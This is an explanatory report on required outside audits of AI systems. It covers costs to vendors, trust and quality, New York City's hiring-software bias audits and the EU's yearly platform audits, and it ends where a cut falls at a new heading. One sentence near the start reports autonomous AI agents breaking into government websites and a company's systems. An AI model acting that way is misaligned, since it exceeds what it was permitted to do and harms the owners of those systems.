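# What required outside review of AI systems costs vendors, and what it does for public trust and model quality

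## What external review is and how its effects can be measured

External review is the examination of a product or a company by people outside that company. In artificial intelligence, the company under review is the vendor, which develops or sells the AI system. The reviewers may be accountants, government testers, specialist laboratories or hired hackers. Vendors long decided for themselves whether to allow outside review. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites laws in New York City, California and the European Union that now require audits or related assessments. It also cites proposals in the US Congress aimed at developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Calls for oversight grew after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Australian government websites and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that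 hosts AI models.

Supporters of laws requiring outside review expect safer products and a public more willing to rely on them, while many vendors expect added costs, delays and leaks. Both groups submitted comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, when it asked in April 2023 how government should hold AI developers to account. The agency received more than 1,400 comments, and *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) drew on them to make the agency's recommendations.

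### Forms of review

In a third-party audit, an independent body checks whether a system or company meets stated criteria and reports a conclusion, as an accountant does when auditing a charity's books. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, in which each model is given the same tasks and scored on them. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave.

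Some products, such as new medicines, cannot be sold until a regulator approves them. In a conformity assessment, a vendor shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements. In the European Union, some products must be assessed by a notified body, a private organisation that a member country has designated for this work.

These activities overlap, and people confuse the terms for them. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, gives red-teaming as an example. Discovering unforeseen harms requires a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try, while checking whether a known safeguard holds requires specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. A law that requires "red-teaming" without specifying the aim could result in either kind of exercise.

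A "third-party" reviewer may not be very independent of the vendor. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit regimes in fields from finance to nursing homes and found wide variation in who chooses the auditor, who pays and who sees the result. In a client-pays audit, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. They argue that if the vendor also sets the scope and access, and the findings have few consequences, the audit may be hard to distinguish from a company checking itself. The Hugging Face breach led to one outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved.

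### Required and voluntary review

Review is mandatory when the law penalizes a vendor for going without it, for example with a fine or a ban on selling the product. The law may still let the vendor choose the reviewer, so a required review can be less independent than a voluntary one. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had voluntarily committed to commission outside checks on whether they follow their own policies for managing severe risks, called safety frameworks (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*).

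Evidence from companies that volunteer for review is easier to find, but it may not apply to companies that the law requires to have it. For example, British law once required certain private companies to have their accounts audited and later made the audit optional. Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary audits versus mandatory audits*, followed companies that bought an audit under both regimes. These companies' credit ratings rose once the audit became optional, even though the audit itself had not changed. Ratings fell for companies that dropped the audit.

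Lennox explains the logic in an article for ISCA, a Singapore accountants' body. If one company chooses to be audited and another declines, a lender will infer that the first is the safer borrower. If both are required to be audited, the lender can no longer make that inference. A mandate therefore removes part of the benefit that companies get from volunteering. The audit itself is still valuable, which is one reason the companies that gave it up fared worse.

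Volunteers may also have been better to begin with. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, runs a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages. The economist David Levine told Congress that this proves little, because firms need a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012). If a hundred average firms adopted the programme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still have improved by luck two years later, and only those could join. Members' injury rates would then show a downward trend that the programme did not cause.

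### What review costs a vendor

The direct cost of a review is the money and effort it takes. Auditors charge fees, senior managers negotiate terms, engineers sit for interviews, and lawyers monitor which documents the company shares. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) cites a comment from Hugging Face that also lists computing and creating and labelling test data as costs.

Delay cost is the income or competitive position a vendor loses because a release waits for a review. A vendor may lose little from a month's delay if it has no close competitor, and a great deal if a rival launches first. This loss doesn't appear on any invoice, so estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the delay.

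Disclosure cost is the loss a vendor suffers when its trade secrets or damaging findings about it reach others. Vendors resist giving auditors deep access for this reason, and Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can sometimes copy a model's abilities through ordinary queries alone. Homewood and colleagues warn that if a review shows a company knew of a possible harm and did nothing, a court may later treat that as evidence of negligence.

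A vendor might protect its secrets in a fairness audit by paying for more testing, but not in an audit meant to detect cheating. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor, while varying how far they could see inside the model, how many queries they could make and how much computing capacity they had. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, extra queries and computing helped more than a deeper look inside. Inside access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer passing off a false response as the model's own. Both experiments used small models built for the purpose, so it is unknown how much extra testing could replace inside access to a commercial system.

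Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. Suppose, with invented figures, that every vendor must buy the same $200,000 review each year. A small vendor with 400 customers paying $5,000 each has $2 million in revenue. If a tenth of that is profit before the review, the fee takes all of it. A large vendor with the same price and profit margin but 400,000 customers makes $200 million in profit, so the fee takes a thousandth of it. To pass the fee on, the small vendor must charge each customer another $500, and the large one another 50 cents. Actual fees rise with the length and complexity of the work, which reduces the difference, but Homewood and colleagues point out that some costs stay the same however narrow the review.

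### Trust and quality

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. A patient shows trust by taking the dose a chatbot recommends, but the chatbot's trustworthiness depends on whether the dose is right. Legitimacy is public acceptance that a company or regulator has the right to make its decisions. Someone may accept that a medicines agency has the right to approve a vaccine and still refuse the injection.

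Researchers measure trust with surveys and experiments on what people choose, and trustworthiness with error counts and accident records. A review can change one without changing the other. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) describes concern about "audit-washing", the use of weak audit criteria to make a system look better than it is. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy under a civil-liberties group's test method while it faced legal action over how it had gathered its photographs. The public may also read too much into an honest audit, a problem that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the expectations gap.

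Review improves a product most directly when outsiders find a fault and the vendor repairs it. But reviewers find only the faults they look for. The US standards agency NIST tested face-recognition products for years without comparing results across demographic groups. Raji and colleagues recount that after outside researchers published an audit comparing groups, NIST did the same and found that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. They also credit outside scrutiny of algorithms in general with several recalls and redesigns.

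External review can also improve quality before it starts. Employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, according to research that Homewood and colleagues cite, and a vendor that knows testers are coming has reason to test first. Approval rules can raise quality by keeping bad products off the market. That benefit is hard to measure because there is no record of the harm an unsold product would have done. The rules may keep out good products too, and their lost benefits are equally hard to measure.

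Review can do damage too. A vendor may shift effort from improving the product to passing the test. Raji and colleagues describe a study of 205 hospitals in England in which patients found the wards cleaner during periods of inspection. Patients benefited from the cleaner wards, but an inspector who saw only those periods would have overrated the hospitals. Review can also slow down updates. If every change to an approved product needs fresh approval, the vendor will be tempted to save changes up, leaving known faults in use for longer. But exempting updates from review is also risky, because Brundage and colleagues caution that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

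### Telling cause from coincidence

Comparing conditions before and after a review requirement took effect can misjudge its impact, because other things change as well. The wording of American audit statements changed noticeably around 1934, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, was created and an audit mandate followed. Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) examined several decades of annual reports and found that most public companies had already been buying audits, and that the new wording seemed to stem from standards that private bodies had initiated rather than from the mandate.

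Workplace inspections show other ways to mismeasure the effects of review. Levine explained that injury rates usually drop back after a sudden spike, and spikes prompt inspections, so the later fall would have happened anyway. Inspectors also make firms keep fuller records, so recorded injuries can rise while actual injuries fall. Comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones is also unreliable, because inspectors seek out dangerous workplaces, which makes the inspected group look worse from the start.

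A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning firms to review at random. With enough firms in each group, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the review, so a later difference between them is probably its effect. California came close to running such a trial from 1996 to 2006, when its safety regulator randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine and two co-authors compared 409 of those firms with 409 similar ones and found 9.4 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower injury costs at the inspected firms.

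The researchers found no detectable harm to business, but they could not rule out a substantial loss. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, with a margin of error running from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent. Levine called randomised evidence the gold standard, but a Department of Labor review with the same title as the study rated this evidence "moderate", because the researchers did not know the full list from which the state had drawn its names and had to find comparison firms by matching. The comparison also leaves out any care that firms took merely because they might be inspected, since both groups lived under the same law and knew an inspector might come.

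Legislators rarely assign legal duties at random, but they often exempt small firms, and researchers can use the size cut-off as a substitute for random assignment. If a law requires review only of companies above a certain size, those just above the cut-off should closely resemble those just below it, so a sudden jump in costs or quality at that point suggests that the requirement caused it. The audit rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on company accounts, contain such a cut-off. The method fails if firms deliberately stay below the cut-off to avoid the duty. It also cannot separate the effect of review from that of other duties that begin at the same size, and its results apply only to companies near the cut-off, so researchers may learn little from it about the largest ones.

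### The arguments for and against requiring review

Those who expect review to pay for itself argue that developers have a conflict of interest when they certify their own software. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports this complaint. Supporters also say that outsiders catch faults before they cause accidents and lawsuits, and that buyers are more willing to buy when they can believe a vendor's claims. One commenter, the Certification Working Group, called the costs modest compared with those of developing a system and small compared with its effects on society. Supporters consider voluntary review inadequate because the market rewards lenient auditors. Levine estimated that each random workplace inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, the kind of savings supporters hope for. Only about $33,000 of that was measured, as a fall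 in compensation costs. For each of those dollars, he added two to five dollars of indirect savings, a ratio taken from an insurer's survey of executives. The estimate leaves out whatever the firms spent on making their workplaces safer.

Critics who expect required audits to be a burden with little gain say that nobody yet knows what a good AI audit consists of. They argue that without mature standards, auditors will measure different things and vendors will pay for paperwork. The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", and NTIA reports this figure along with the objection that small businesses would suffer most. Some commenters predicted that audits would become rote checklists and that reviewers would come to serve the companies they review, a problem known as capture. BSA, a software industry group, argued that if the law forces companies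 to publish their internal assessments, they will look less hard for problems and the public will end up knowing less.

Neither side based its figures for AI on a measured comparison of firms with and without a duty of review. The two estimates of cost are compatible, because a few hundred thousand dollars is negligible in the budget of a frontier model but could close a ten-person firm. Goodman favoured requiring independent evaluation of high-risk systems as needed, and for some of them both before release and on an ongoing basis. NTIA thought the costs manageable and relayed several proposals for reducing them. One would let auditors run specific queries on a vendor's data without taking possession of it, which would reduce both the vendor's exposure from disclosure and the price of the audit.

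## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an outside auditor has measured, within the past year, how it treats applicants of different races and sexes. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Researchers have since looked for employers' audits, analysed the published reports and interviewed auditors, but nobody has been able to establish whether hiring became fairer.

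### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or related statistical methods to score, rank or sort job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. An employer needs an audit if it relies on the software's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

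Employers therefore have a large say in whether the law applies to them. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring program. One bases 60 per cent of its decision on the score and 40 per cent on an interview, so it needs an audit. The other reverses the weights, so it doesn't need one. Each company makes this judgment itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

A covered employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also tell applicants about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, though the law does not specify whether violations are counted by system, applicant or job posting.

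Local Law 144 makes the employer that uses the software, not the vendor, responsible for ensuring it has been audited, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. A vendor may still commission an audit for its customers to use. The city does not approve auditors, but an auditor must be impartial and cannot work for the employer or vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor. If the audit finds a disparity, the law does not require the employer to fix the software or stop using it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

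### The impact ratio

The audit's central measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If 400 men and 300 women apply for a job and the software advances 200 men and 135 women, the selection rates are 50 per cent and 45 per cent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, so men get a ratio of 1.00 and women get 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If the software only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants instead of the selection rate.

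US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 complies with the city's law but also gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

The ratio does not measure whether the software picks good workers. Software that chose people at random would get ratios close to 1.00 if enough people applied. The required audit also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, though employers have long discriminated on all three grounds.

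A ratio based on the median can miss bias among higher scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, giving a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, women reach the interview at a quarter of the men's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs.

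Ratios for small groups are unstable. In one of the city's worked examples, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 because 3 of 12 scored above the median. One more high scorer would have raised it to 0.44. Auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

Auditors also leave out applicants whose race or sex they do not know. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect the results. Suppose the software selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants did not state their group. If all *x* belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*), if the software rejected them all, and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if it selected them all. In the first example above, suppose a further 100 applicants did not give their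 sex and all were women. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 135/400, about 34 per cent, to 235/400, about 59 per cent. With the men's rate held at 50 per cent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.18, although the audit would report 0.90.

### Few employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, a group of 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

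Even these low figures may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included companies they already knew had published audits. Most of the others on the list employed Cornell graduates, who tend to take professional jobs. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also use no hiring software, or use it in a way the law does not cover. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit and be hiding it. Outsiders cannot tell which, so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

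Some employers paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to post it, according to several auditors. Wright and colleagues report this from interviews that Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) conducted for *Auditing Work* with 17 auditors and other experts working with the law. Auditors also had the impression that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8 for some group. But only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, which suggests that employers mainly publish flattering results. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not answer when the researchers asked why.

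A lawyer might well advise a client to withhold a bad audit, since a discrimination lawsuit can cost more than the city's fines, but the difference is not always large. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for one continuous violation at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. They also cite a $365,000 federal settlement over software that rejected older applicants. Withholding an audit makes the most sense for employers that do not expect the city to collect the fine.

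### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and had found 44 reports by November 2024. These covered 116 audits, because one report can deal with several tools or jobs. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published a report. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits.

The two studies counted different things, which may explain why that result looks so different from the 9 low ratios out of 386. A single audit contains many ratios, such as the 23 in the city's worked example for a résumé screener. If each of those 23 had an independent 3 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about half of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. The later study also covered many more audits.

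Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Where the audits disclosed the number of unknown applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could really be below 0.8. This worst case places every unknown applicant in a single group, which the researchers consider unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

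Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows artificial "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16 per cent of the reports relied on it. In some cases the auditor gave made-up applicants scores from a random-number generator, so the audit cannot show how the software treats real people.

Other audits combined the records of several employers, which the law also allows. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies appeared to share results for tools from the vendor HireVue. If one employer in the pool sets a cut-off that shuts out a group, the average across all the employers can hide the effect.

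The auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting data because vendors withheld records to protect trade secrets and sensitive data, and because of confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers. One client had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male, although the city forbids guessed data. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick out the rows of data that gave excellent results.

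The interviewees also disagreed about what independence means. Some thought an auditor should never advise a client on fixing problems, while others said working closely with clients led to better data and better audits. A few early audits were done by another department of the same employer. The rule does not limit changes of auditor, so employers could shop for a favorable one, but almost all of those that published reports in both 2023 and 2024 kept the same auditor.

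### Enforcement

The city relied mostly on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law. In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department in charge. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

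The 17 potential violations, none of them proven, concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, because the city took their names from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Neither check covered the much larger number of employers that had published nothing, so the figures indicate how carefully the city read audits but don't measure how many employers broke the law.

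The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, seek technical help and check that employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to look for violators beyond those named in complaints, or to fully investigate all 17 potential violations.

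Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller found that enforcement had been rare. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 that they might face more investigations and higher penalties. In August the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still presenting the Comptroller's findings to employers as a current development. It is unclear whether the city has fined anyone since the Comptroller's review. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how such tools affect employees.

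### Who pays, and how much

No reliable public figure exists for the price of one of these audits. In a letter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that a strict definition of independence would lead to "higher costs", but it gave no figure. The Chamber's general estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars for an AI audit is a poor guide here, because the required calculation is simple once the auditor has the data.

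Groves and colleagues found that disputes with vendors over access to data lengthened the audits. One auditor said the city had also caused delays and extra work by changing the scoring formula from the average to the median during the rulemaking.

The employer is legally responsible for having an audit, but it does not have to pay the whole cost. In the city's example, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor records from several customers. If 20 employers rely on one audit, each may pay only a small part of the fee, or the vendor may pay it and recover the money through its prices. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

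One interviewee said the first hurdle for many auditors was clients asking whether an audit was a good use of resources. That interviewee and another said that advising companies on AI was more lucrative than audits alone. The fee may not have been the main deterrent, though. Employers that paid for an audit and then hid it had already met the direct cost, so they were avoiding the consequences of disclosing it.

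### Fairness and trust

No study shows that the law made hiring software less biased. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same tools in the same way over several years. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare reports from 2023 and 2024 but found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 from 2023. Some successors covered new periods, while others appeared to reuse the old data. Without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether the software had changed. Even if the published ratios had risen, it might have been because employers with bad results stopped publishing.

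The law changed what some companies do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits had led clients to document their AI systems and think about using them responsibly. Whether applicants benefited is unknown. If an employer stops using the software, people make the decisions instead, and they may be more or less biased than the software. Local Law 144 does not require employers to publish the same ratios for human reviewers.

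No study has measured whether the audits made applicants more trusting. Few applicants are likely to have seen an audit. The students often failed to find one within 30 minutes, despite clicking through an average of 19 pages. None of the reports they found explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Evidence on whether outside review raises trust has to come from surveys and experiments elsewhere.

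### Would a stronger law have worked?

One defence of mandatory audits is that New York never properly tested them, because the law covered too few employers and the city barely enforced it. There is good evidence for this. In January 2023 the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp, which represents workers, warned the city that the law's exceptions threatened to "swallow" it. Interviewees familiar with the law's drafting said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of covered software. *Auditing Work* blames vague definitions, a narrow scope and the decision to put the whole duty on employers, who often cannot inspect the software they use.

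The Comptroller concluded that city officials could investigate without a complaint but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues believed that officials needed a complaint first.

There are also signs that the audits could detect disparities. About half of the published audits contained a low ratio, even though employers had reason to withhold bad results. One auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, saying they first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and finally accepted the result.

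This defence explains why so many employers published nothing, but not why the published audits, which came mostly from employers that had accepted the duty, were so weak. The law lets auditors use test data, pooled records and a median score even if no employer uses it as a cut-off. It also lets them leave applicants whose race or sex is unknown out of the ratios. Stricter enforcement of the same rules would have produced more audits with the same faults. This law would also still have let an employer keep using the software after an accurate audit showed serious bias.

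Better rules could correct many of these faults, so New York's experience does not prove that audits cannot work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, that auditors report how much missing data could change each ratio, and that they measure disparities across the whole range of scores. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the result. They also suggest a minimum ratio. A low ratio would then have consequences, but employers would also have a stronger reason to choose data that raise the ratio, so someone other than the employer and its auditor would have to check the data.

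## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union's audits of online platforms have a stronger regulator than New York's bias audits, which received little official scrutiny. Under the 2022 Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they obey the Act. The auditor's report goes to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. In the first round, in late 2024, auditors found at least one breach at 18 of 19 services. They found proportionally fewer breaches a year later, but it is hard to tell how much the platforms had improved.

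### How Article 37 works

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an audit of any service that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Facebook, TikTok, Amazon, Google Search and Wikipedia all qualify. Smaller platforms share many of the Act's duties but need no audit. In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million EU users for it (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). ChatGPT's extra duties take effect by January 2027, so its first audit is still to come.

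Each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards meant to keep the auditor independent. The firm must not have sold the platform other services in the previous twelve months, its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. It must also have expertise in risk management and in the technology, which leaves few candidates. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert). The social network X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired a smaller specialist firm, Holistic AI.

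For each duty in the Act, the auditor's conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks or suggests improvements, or "negative" if it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who lacks the evidence to reach a conclusion may issue a disclaimer of opinion instead, but must explain why.

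Unless the audit result is fully positive, the platform has a month to respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply. The public can eventually read the audit report, the response and the platform's assessment of the risks it creates, except for confidential passages.

### How auditors tested the algorithms

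Much of the technology these audits cover is AI, because platforms use machine learning to recommend videos, remove illegal posts and choose who sees an advertisement. The Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and to offer at least one feed that does not use profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. They must also assess each year whether their algorithms endanger children, elections or public health. These duties are separate from those in the EU AI Act.

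Auditors have checked these duties in very different ways. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four first-round reports: EY's on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG's on TikTok. For each of three duties, it records the work the auditor reported, the evidence cited and the conclusion reached.

One duty was to give users control over their recommendations. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after a change of settings and concluded that the settings had an effect, but it did not report its size. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach, so a setting that had no effect could have passed. KPMG said it could not tell whether TikTok's settings had worked all year, because it did not have evidence on every change to the recommendation system.

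The Act also bans advertising based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, EY treated users' stated ages as reasonable certainty, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. EY wrote that YouTube's system sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but did not publish the method or the error rate.

The third duty bans targeting advertisements by sensitive traits such as health or sexual orientation. To check compliance, the auditors relied on YouTube's list of permitted targeting options, Meta's contracts with advertisers and TikTok's blocked keywords. None of these checks would reveal an advertiser who reached people with these traits through permitted options, for example by targeting an interest common among patients with a particular disease.

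KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that its evidence was limited, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions without publishing supporting statistics. A platform may therefore look worse because its auditor was more candid. But Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of four reports by two firms. The confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests, and the sample is too small to show how auditors in general work.

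A broader look at the first round of audits supports some of their concerns. Holznagel notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's YouTube report expressly gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and that KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on the feed without profiling after they chose it. EY's reports did not mention this problem.

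EY had also agreed with Meta, which owns both services, that it would not interpret the law, so the audits relied on Meta's own definitions. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook's threshold starts at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that one of its definitions was inadequate. This is partly because the Commission's audit rules set no common benchmarks. Zornetta reports that large audit firms warned during the drafting that the lack of benchmarks would make the results hard to compare.

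Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests in which software poses as users. Their example uses two sets of accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. Each account watches videos on its assigned interests for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor counts how many advertisements match those interests. They propose that if the younger accounts do not see significantly fewer matching advertisements, the platform is profiling minors.

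That last step is unsound because, with few accounts, a real difference between the groups could easily fail to reach statistical significance, making a compliant platform appear to break the rules. Accounts that state their true ages also cannot show what happens to children who lie about theirs. The researchers acknowledge that such tests are technically demanding, hard to repeat and often unrealistic, and they want them to supplement ordinary audits. But these tests observe what the algorithm does, whereas a platform's own description of it may be wrong. In one earlier study they cite, 34 per cent of the videos TikTok recommended to accounts that had never posted a comment came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

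### Opinions withheld during investigations

Auditors often gave no opinion on the duties that most worried the European Commission. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform over it. In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers of opinion on the duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to assess and reduce risks. EY withheld its conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook.

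The auditors' stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. An auditor who passes a platform could be embarrassed a few months later if the Commission publishes internal documents showing a breach. Albert suspects that the firms also fear being sued or disciplined if their opinion conflicts with the Commission's.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation, and that an auditor's job is to judge the available evidence. EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. If the possibility of unseen evidence prevented a conclusion, auditors could rarely reach one about any large company. The Commission's audit rules do allow auditors to withhold a conclusion for lack of evidence, so the dispute is over whether an open investigation counts as a lack of evidence. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally settled the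 question as of December 2025.

### How X replaced its auditor

FTI Consulting's audit of X showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion while the Commission was investigating the same platform. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over how it managed risks. FTI audited X's risk-management duties and was the only first-round auditor to give a negative conclusion on duties of this kind. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but could not produce the document.

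FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way to reduce harm. FTI thought X should also have considered the harm from leaving the posts up.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Every conclusion BDO did reach was positive or positive with comments, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations.

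This looks like auditor shopping, which means replacing a critical auditor with one expected to be milder. X could predict BDO's approach because BDO belonged to the group that had issued the guidance. But the Act allows a change of auditor at any time, and some other EU laws require periodic changes to keep auditors independent. The sequence of events makes the motive plausible but does not prove it.

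Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, so auditor shopping was not widespread. Platforms could still influence their auditors without switching. A platform with a lenient auditor has no reason to leave, and an auditor may soften its findings to keep a client who never openly threatens to. A critical auditor can also keep its client. FTI gave Pornhub a failing mark on child protection two years in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). To measure how much the client's power over the auditor affects the findings, researchers would need to compare audits under different payment arrangements, as a trial in Gujarat did with factory auditors.

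Zornetta notes that FTI, though severe overall, found X compliant with its duty to give researchers access to public data, while the Commission's preliminary findings accused X of breaching that duty.

### Did the platforms improve?

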